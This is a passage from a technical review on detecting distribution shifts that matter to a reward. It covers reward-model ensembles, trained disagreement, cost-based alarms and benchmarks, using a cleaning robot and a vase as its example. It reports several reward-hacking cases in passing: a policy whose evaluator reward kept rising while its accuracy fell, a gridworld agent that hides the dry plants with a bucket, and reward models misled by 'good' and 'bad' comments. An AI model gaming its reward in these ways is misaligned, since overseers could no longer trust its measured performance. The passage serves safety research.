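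For example, suppose the cleaning robot collects 40 grams of dirt and breaks a vase, and all five models predict 40 points. If nobody wanted the vase, 40 is right and the shared error is zero. If the designers would subtract 20 points for the broken vase, the right score is 20 and all five models are 20 points too high. The disagreement among the models is zero in both cases.

An unmentioned feature can easily cause a shared error of this kind. Suppose that some training offices did contain vases and the robot broke a few, but the designed reward never changed as a result. Every model then has good evidence for a vase weight of zero, so the models agree, and they are all correct about the designed reward. Their disagreement can't reveal a feature that the labels consistently omitted, though it can reveal what the training data left undetermined.

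Measuring the shared error therefore requires an outside judgement of quality, which also has errors. If the outside judge's error has variance τ², comparing every reward model with that judge adds τ² to the estimate of the shared error and leaves disagreement unchanged. Two judges with independent errors can correct for this, because the judges' errors cancel on average when the models' differences from one judge are multiplied by their differences from the other. In a simulation where the variance of the mean error was 0.625, one noisy judge gave an estimate of 1.626 and two gave 0.623.

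### How much real reward models share

Afrin and Shihab also tested five public reward models: three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. They express the benefit of averaging J models as an effective number of independent models:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors. A panel of four, with two DeBERTa models and one from each of the other families, had an effective size of about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. The researchers measured errors against a single reward model built on Llama, so some of the apparent overlap may come from that model's own mistakes.

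It was hard to find a second reward model for the correction. The Llama-based and Mistral-based models both scored answers from another language model. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions, where answers that scored higher on one model tended to score lower on the other.

Mathematics problems offer a better check because a program can compare each answer with the correct one. In a second test, the researchers generated 32 answers to each problem and used all 31 possible combinations of the five models to choose among them. Using all five models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points and reduced how much the chosen answer's quality was overstated. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement gave 10.8% correct choices, compared with 10.0% for the plain average, a difference well within the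 margin of error. The test was hard for every method because only 3% of the generated answers were correct.

### Models with different origins

One possible remedy is to make the models more different. Eisenstein and colleagues' results partly support this, since varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying the fine-tuning seed. Models from different developers should differ even more.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tried this with four evaluators from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. A language model solved school mathematics problems, and its reward was the average log-probability the evaluators gave to "Yes" when asked to assess a solution. Accuracy rose at first, then fell with longer training while the average reward continued to rise.

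Using evaluators from different families did not by itself prevent reward hacking. The experiment is less informative about disagreement, because the average can rise when all four evaluators give inflated scores or when one gives a severely inflated score. In the second case, the spread would have been a warning sign. One of the four evaluators was also the model being trained, so the panel was less independent than it sounds.

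For the cleaning robot, reward models with different pretraining might well disagree about vases if their reward training included none, since each model would have learned different associations with glass and flowers. If the reward training data included broken vases with no loss of reward, different pretraining would help much less, because all the models would learn from the same misleading labels.

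### Uncertainty that grows with distance

Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that explicitly represent how far an input is from the preference data. With such a method, the reward estimate for an answer made entirely of lists should be uncertain even if every ensemble member scores the answer highly.

Several recent methods estimate uncertainty without comparing complete models. *RewardUQ* (2026) gives a common framework for reward models that predict upper and lower bounds as well as a reward, and the gap between the bounds could serve as a novelty score. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) freezes a language model, estimates the uncertainty of a small output layer with about 512 parameters, and uses that uncertainty to choose which questions to ask people. For a linear output layer, this uncertainty is the variance of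 the reward across the plausible weights, which is the same score one can build from inverse reward design. Training data narrow the plausible weights in the directions they cover, so the variance is larger for inputs that extend in other directions.

Some of these methods include uncertainty unrelated to novelty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* reduces the reward both where the reward model's predictions are uncertain and where human annotations are inconsistent. This is sensible for training an agent, but people can disagree about familiar answers, and a novelty detector should not flag those answers.

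Like Miao and colleagues' outlier test for hacked answers, these methods depend on the representation. They miss a vase if the frozen features leave it out, and can react to new paint if the features keep colour.

### Training models to disagree

Ordinary ensembles leave disagreement to chance. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, instead train new models to disagree. Given a classifier f, they look for another classifier g that still labels the old data P correctly but contradicts f as often as possible on a batch of new data Q. Apart from a constant factor, g minimizes

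Σ_P ℓ(g(x), y) + λ Σ_Q ℓ̃(g(x), f(x))

The first term is the usual penalty for mispredicting the labels y, and the second penalizes agreement with f. The researchers set λ to 1/(|Q| + 1), where |Q| is the number of new inputs, so that disagreeing on the entire batch counts for less than getting one more old example right. They train up to five of these classifiers in turn, each on the inputs where the earlier ones still agreed with f.

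g can easily contradict f on the new inputs if the old data don't determine how to label them, but otherwise it can't do so without losing accuracy on the old data. The method repeats the procedure on ordinary data that f has not seen, and raises an alarm if the disagreement rate on the new batch exceeds the 95th percentile of the rates from these repeats. The variant that did best overall uses the uncertainty of the classifiers' combined predictions instead of the disagreement rate.

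The researchers tested this on new photographs resembling those in CIFAR-10, tissue images from another hospital, and heart patients from other places. The table shows the share of shifts that each method detected from only ten new examples, with false alarms limited to 5%.

| Method | Photographs | Tissue images | Heart patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 5% | 16% | 11% |
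| Ordinary ensemble, uncertainty | 33% | 14% | 13% |
| Trained disagreement, uncertainty | 35% | 97% | 45% |

The improvement on tissue images is very large. On heart patients, trained disagreement used decision trees while the other two methods used neural networks, so the model type could also have affected that comparison. All three shifts made the original classifier less accurate, so the tests measure how often a method misses harmful changes, but not how often it reacts to harmless ones.

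Ginsberg and colleagues studied classifiers but expect the method to extend to models that predict a quantity. For the cleaning robot, the second reward model would have to fit every training room while giving the room with the vase a different reward than the first model does. Training could achieve this by setting the vase weight to −20, which changes nothing in rooms without vases. Weight decay would no longer keep the vase weight near zero, because training now pushes it away from zero. But training could set a weight for green paint just as freely, so the alarm would sound for the paint as well.

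The outcome also depends on which functions the models can represent. Ginsberg and colleagues explain that very flexible models can disagree about inputs close to the training data, so more kinds of shift count as harmful. Models that are too simple to express the true rule may be unable to disagree about shifts that matter. A reward model whose features leave out vases is too simple in this way. The method also needs several new examples and some retraining, so it is better suited to a nightly check than to warning a robot of an imminent collision.

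### Alarms based on task cost

The cost-based detector by Farid and colleagues uses measured results instead of predictions. Each run of the robot has a cost between 0 and 1. After n runs in new conditions, the detector raises an alarm if the average cost exceeds

C̄ + √(ln(1/δ′) / (2n))

C̄ is an upper bound on the average training cost with probability 1 − δ. The second term accounts for chance increases in cost in the new runs, and δ′ is the probability that this term is too small. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most δ + δ′.

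For the arm that grasped mugs, C̄ was 0.1, δ was 0.01 and the limit on false alarms was 5%, so δ′ was 0.04. With ten attempts, the second term is 0.40, so the average cost has to exceed 0.50 to set off the alarm, and an arm that failed four times in ten would not set it off. With a hundred attempts, the threshold falls to 0.23. The guarantee makes the detector slow to react to moderate losses.

In return, it rarely reacts to harmless changes. When a new arrangement of obstacles in the drone simulation barely changed the average cost, it flagged 0.1% of the batches of ten environments, while the two standard detectors flagged 100% and 98.6%. It also detected wind from a fan in tests with a real drone, although the drone's policy received only depth images, in which wind is invisible. Reward models that received the same images could not have detected the wind by disagreeing.

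The vase poses the opposite problem, because it appears in the robot's camera images but the designed cost does not include damage to it. The table shows how each method would probably respond to an unmentioned feature, and to harmless green paint for comparison. These are inferences from how the methods work, since nobody has run this test.

| Method | Vase, never seen in training | Vase, seen in training but never penalized | Green paint, never seen in training |
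|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | Alarm if the models happen to differ about vases | Silent | Alarm if the models happen to differ about green |
| Distance-aware uncertainty | Alarm if the features retain vases | Silent | Alarm if the features retain colour |
| Trained disagreement | Alarm if the models can represent vases | Silent | Alarm if the models can represent colour |
| Cost-based alarm | Silent | Silent | Silent if the robot cleans as well as before |

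The middle column contains no alarms because every method assumes the designed reward treats familiar things correctly. One way around this is to let people supply the cost. Farid and colleagues' guarantee does not depend on where the cost comes from, so the office staff could record a 1 for each day they find something damaged and a 0 otherwise. This would cover vases, wet floors and anything else they care about. But if the bound from training were 0.05 and the other settings stayed the same, an alarm within ten days would require damage on at least five of them.

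## Benchmarks that separate harmless changes from reward-relevant ones

Nobody has yet tested whether a vase sets off these detectors more readily than green paint does. Testing this requires a benchmark with both kinds of change and a measure of how much each one matters to the people in the office. Existing benchmarks supply most of what is needed, but none of those below combines nuisance shifts, reward-relevant shifts and unmentioned features.

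### What a fair test needs

A fair test varies harmless and relevant changes independently. RewardBench, a standard test of language reward models, does not do this in its mathematics problems. The right answer always appears in a box and the wrong one always follows a heading, so a model could get a perfect score from the format alone. When Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues swapped the two formats in *reWordBench* (2025), accuracy fell in one case from more than 95% to 73%.

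The cleaning robot's test therefore needs rooms with white walls and rooms with green walls, each with and without a vase. The test includes the green room with a vase because new paint may raise the novelty score so much that adding a vase makes no further difference.

The labels must come from the intended reward. In a simulation, researchers can write that reward down, hide it from every network they train, and use it only to judge what the robot does. They can run the robot through the same room with and without a change, and label the change relevant if the intended reward differs noticeably.

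A benchmark should also compare detectors' scores for relevant changes with their scores for harmless ones, not only with scores for the training data. Suppose two detectors both give ordinary rooms scores that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Detector A's scores are 2.33 higher on average for all changed rooms, while Detector B's are 2.33 higher on average for rooms with relevant changes and no higher for rooms with harmless ones.

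| Invented AUROCs | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless changes against training rooms | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Relevant changes against training rooms | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| An equal mix of both against training rooms | 0.95 | 0.725 |
| Relevant changes against harmless ones | 0.50 | 0.95 |

With the threshold at the 99th percentile of ordinary scores, A flags half of all changed rooms, whether the change is relevant or harmless, while B flags half of the relevant changes and 1% of the harmless ones. A benchmark that counts every changed room as a positive would still rank A above B.

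### Altered physics and noisy sensors

*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) presents 150 altered versions of three standard simulations. The changes were to gravity, masses, lengths and forces in CartPole and Pendulum, and added noise, blur or coarse pixels in images from the video game Pong. The novelty score was the spread of outputs from several networks, or from repeated runs of one network with random parts switched off.

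They ran the trained agents in the altered versions and tested the detectors on those where the agents failed. This usefully makes the positive cases relevant to the designed reward, but it also discards the versions in which an agent coped, which would have made good nuisance cases.

The main results are the best of several training runs, which makes the detectors look more reliable than they are. In CartPole with eight times the usual gravity, one method's best run had an AUROC of 0.992, but its five runs averaged 0.824 and the worst scored 0.693. In Pendulum, no method averaged more than 0.684 on any of the reported changes.

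Nasvytis and colleagues object that such benchmarks add fresh noise at every step, whereas dust on a camera lens distorts a whole series of readings in the same way. In their tests, noise is present from the start of an episode, and at a random moment it becomes correlated over time:

Y_t = φ Y_{t−1} + ε_t

Here Y_t is the error at step t, ε_t is fresh noise, and φ is a number such as 0.95, so most of each error carries over to the next step. The labels change from normal to anomalous at the switch. PEDM, which checks its predictions one step at a time, did little better than chance.

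The three noise levels reflect how much reward an agent loses, but the noise is equally strong before and after the switch that the detector has to find. The levels therefore do not measure how much harm the switch itself does.

Nasvytis and colleagues also ran an older set of tests with minor and severe versions of each change. In CartPole, DEXTER's AUROC was lower for the severe version of all five changes. For noise in the agent's actions, DEXTER's AUROC was 0.75 for the minor version and 0.55 for the severe one, while PEDM's rose from 0.66 to 0.98. DEXTER needs several steps of data, and a severe change probably topples the pole before that many steps have passed.

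Aljaafari and colleagues summarize other benchmarks, whose changes include wind from one side and sensors that drift or shut down. These benchmarks also group changes by what they alter, not by how much they matter to the agent's reward.

### Keys, doors and lava

*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) is a toolkit that alters a small grid world partway through training. In a typical world, the agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. The toolkit's 11 ready-made changes are grouped by how they affect the length of the best solution. Barriers make it longer, for example by requiring two keys. Shortcuts make it shorter, for example by making lava safe to cross. Deltas leave the length unchanged, for example by changing which key opens the door.

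A delta does real harm to an agent that keeps fetching the old key, even though it sounds like a nuisance shift. In a baseline test with such a change, the agent at first did hardly better than a random one and took about 300,000 further steps to settle into a new routine. But moving the goal may have little effect on an agent that trained with goals in many places. Researchers therefore have to run the agent to find out which changes matter to it.

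NovGrid leaves out changes to the agent's reward, and its metrics measure how well an agent adapts, not whether a detector reacts. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) notes that many of NovGrid's changes are also invisible until the agent encounters them. For example, a blue key looks the same before and after it starts to open the door, so no representation of a single image can reveal the difference. A detector would have to track actions and their results.

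Zollicoffer and colleagues tested detectors on altered grids. Their world-model detector had an AUROC of 0.94 when the door disappeared but only 0.73 when lava appeared. That was its lowest result on the five changes, although lava was arguably the most dangerous of them. In the submarine game Seaquest, the same detector flagged an unlimited supply of oxygen almost immediately and had an AUROC of at least 0.99, even though this change makes the game easier. Its AUROC was therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a change was.

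### Colours, cameras and backgrounds

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) provides changes that are meant to be irrelevant to reward. It alters the colours, camera position or background in six simulated control tasks without changing the physics. Researchers can set the intensity of each type of distraction separately.

Changes that didn't affect the physics still hurt the agents' performance. On intensity scales from 0 to 1, the best agents trained without distractions lost half their score at 0.6 for colour changes and 0.2 for camera changes. Blending in less than 10% of a new background had the same effect. A detector would be right to raise an alarm in those cases. Only milder changes can serve as nuisance shifts, and how mild they must be depends on both the agent and the type of change.

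Distractions also compound. In one comparison, an agent kept 88% of its score with camera changes, 92% with colour changes and 60% with new backgrounds. If these effects were independent, the agent would keep about 49% with all three at once (0.88 × 0.92 × 0.60), but it kept only 39%. Two changes that are harmless separately could therefore be harmful together, so each combination needs its own label.

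The suite includes no reward-relevant shifts, but it builds on the same family of simulated bodies in which Zollicoffer and colleagues changed friction and damping. Researchers could use existing software to build much of a test of both harmless and reward-relevant changes, by recolouring a walking figure, changing the friction under its feet, or doing both.

Among experiments on real robots, the towel-folding experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to such a benchmark, since it includes both harmless clutter and obstructions that matter. A fuller version would also vary the lamps and the background, each with and without an obstruction. It would also include a feature that the reward doesn't account for, such as a wet patch on the table that stains the towels but doesn't reduce the robot's reward for folding them.

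### Worlds with a hidden reward

The hidden performance function in Leike and colleagues' toy worlds provides the right kind of labels. In four of the worlds, both agents they trained earned high rewards but did badly on the hidden function. In one of these, the agent earns reward for tomato plants that look watered. If it walks to a certain cell, it puts a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered while the real ones dry out.

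But the bucket is present from the start of training, so it isn't novel when the agent learns to use it. In one world, a bridge over a lake of lava does move by one cell after training, and the agents respond erratically, sometimes running straight into the lava. The visible reward in that world is correct, so nothing relevant is missing from it. To test whether an agent detects new features that the visible reward omits, researchers could train it without the bucket and add the bucket later.

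*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) uses a larger world in which the designed reward ignores patterns of green cells. It measures damage by comparing the patterns at the end of an episode with those that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The damage score is 0 for no damage and rises by about 4 for each disturbed pattern, so the label is graded, like reward.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses five worlds from *AI Safety Gridworlds* and adds text versions, including a database migration and a compliance review. The agent's instructions leave out what makes an action dangerous. Such tasks could extend the test to language agents if some features appeared only after training.

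| Benchmark | Nuisance shifts? | Reward-relevant shifts? | Unmentioned features? | Key result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, altered physics and images | Left out of the test | Yes | No | Ensemble AUROC for a longer CartPole pole: best run 0.993, average 0.883 |
| Nasvytis and colleagues, time-correlated noise | Not labelled | Not labelled | No | With noisy observations, PEDM averages 0.59; DEXTER leads in 17 of 18 settings |
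| Balloch and colleagues, NovGrid | Only for some agents | Yes | No | Reward falls to about 0.05 after the key changes, then recovers to 0.8 |
| Stone and colleagues, visual distractions | Yes, if mild | Only by impairing the agent's vision | No | One agent's average falls from 820 to 317 with all three distractions |
| Leike and colleagues, toy worlds | No | Yes, when the bridge moves | Yes, but present in training | Average reward of −72.5 and −78.5 after the bridge moves |
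| *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, green cells | No | Not as a separate change | Yes | Separate score for damage that the reward ignores |

### Rewording answers without changing their meaning

Researchers who test language reward models can easily produce harmless changes by rewriting text. Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of alteration to RewardBench, such as paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code. Some were less harmless, such as adding the comment "bad" to each line of the better program and "good" to each line of the worse one.

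Each problem has a better and a worse answer, and the researchers checked whether the reward model still preferred the better one after the alterations. They compared rankings because an alteration can justify a lower score. For example, quotation marks make an answer uglier, but adding them to both answers should not change the ranking. All ten leading reward models they tested lost accuracy, in many cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing.

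Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. This training also made the model more robust to alterations that were not paraphrases.

| Type of question | Standard model: original | Standard model: altered | Paraphrase-trained: original | Paraphrase-trained: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
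| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The safety row shows a risk of testing only harmless changes, which is that a less accurate model can have a smaller drop in accuracy. The new model was less accurate than the old one on both the original and the altered safety questions, yet its drop was 5.8 percentage points instead of 9.2. A model that guessed at random would have no drop. On the other three types of question, the new model did improve, because it was more accurate on the altered versions.

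Srivastava and colleagues later tested their causally trained reward models on the same benchmark. *RM-Bench* (2024) measures more directly whether reward models favor style over substance. Even the best of the nearly 40 models it tested struggled to beat chance when differences in style interfered with the choice.

These benchmarks evaluate a reward model's preferences, but their texts could also be used to evaluate a novelty score. One of Wu and colleagues' problems has a correct answer of 76 degrees and a wrong answer of 90 degrees. Writing each answer in both formats gives four versions, and a good detector should react more to a change of answer than to a change of format.

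### The missing experiment

An experiment that measured the same shifts in all four spaces would settle most of these questions. Researchers could simulate the cleaning robot with its usual designed reward and training offices, which contain no vases. The intended reward would also subtract 20 points for a broken vase, and no network would receive any information about that penalty.

The researchers then create 500 new floor plans and make twelve versions of each. Each version has nothing harmful, two kilograms of soil, or a vase on the robot's route. It also has no harmless change, green walls, dimmer lamps, or an empty cardboard box the size of the vase. The box is a control for detectors that react to any new object.

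The researchers run the robot in each version of the room and compare its intended reward with its intended reward in the unchanged room. They could count a difference of less than 1 point as harmless and one of more than 5 as relevant, and report the cases in between separately. If the dimmer lamps make the robot miss a lot of dirt, they count as relevant, even if the researchers expected them to be harmless. The detectors receive only images from before the robot touches the soil or the object, so that an alarm could still prevent damage.

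The four spaces are the raw pixels, the features of a frozen vision network pretrained on photographs, the last hidden layer of a reward model, and the predicted rewards of five such models. Each needs at least two scoring rules, such as the distance to the nearest training image and the Mahalanobis distance, because Rabanser and colleagues found that the best representation can depend on the test. The disagreement among the five predictions is an additional score. All the reward models should learn from rooms visited by the same robot. Luo and colleagues warn that otherwise a representation can look better at filtering noise merely because its agent keeps revisiting similar situations.

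If a detector cannot separate two groups of m and n independent rooms, the standard error of its AUROC is

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

With 500 rooms in each group, this is 0.018, so chance differences would rarely exceed 0.04. Random variation between training runs matters more. In Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's test with high gravity, the five runs had a standard deviation of 0.112, so their average has a standard error of 0.05. Twenty runs with the same spread would reduce it to 0.025, so extra computing time is better used for more training runs than for more rooms.

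Several controls would help interpret the results. Comparing two random halves of the unchanged rooms should give an AUROC of about 0.5. A vision network with random weights would show how much of the response comes from the network's structure. A simple classifier trained on the correct labels would show whether a space contains information about the vase, even if the novelty score misses it. The researchers could also repeat the training with vases that the robot breaks without lowering its designed reward. The vases would then be familiar, so most of the alarms for them should disappear.

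| Space | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Raw observations | Vases score above paint and lamps, and the classifier finds vases in the pixels but not in the other spaces |
| General-purpose features | Vases score above paint and lamps by a wider margin than in any other space |
| Reward-trained features | Soil scores above every harmless change, and vases do at least as well as in general-purpose features |
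| Outputs of several reward models | Disagreement is higher for vases than for paint in nearly all of the 20 training runs |

The results for soil and vases should stay separate, because an average could hide that a detector catches all the soil and none of the vases. The comparison between the vase and the cardboard box is the hardest, because both objects are new and neither distance nor disagreement measures how much people value an object. If the AUROC for this comparison is close to 0.5 in every space, the designers will have to accept some alarms for cardboard boxes or tell the robot which objects people care about.
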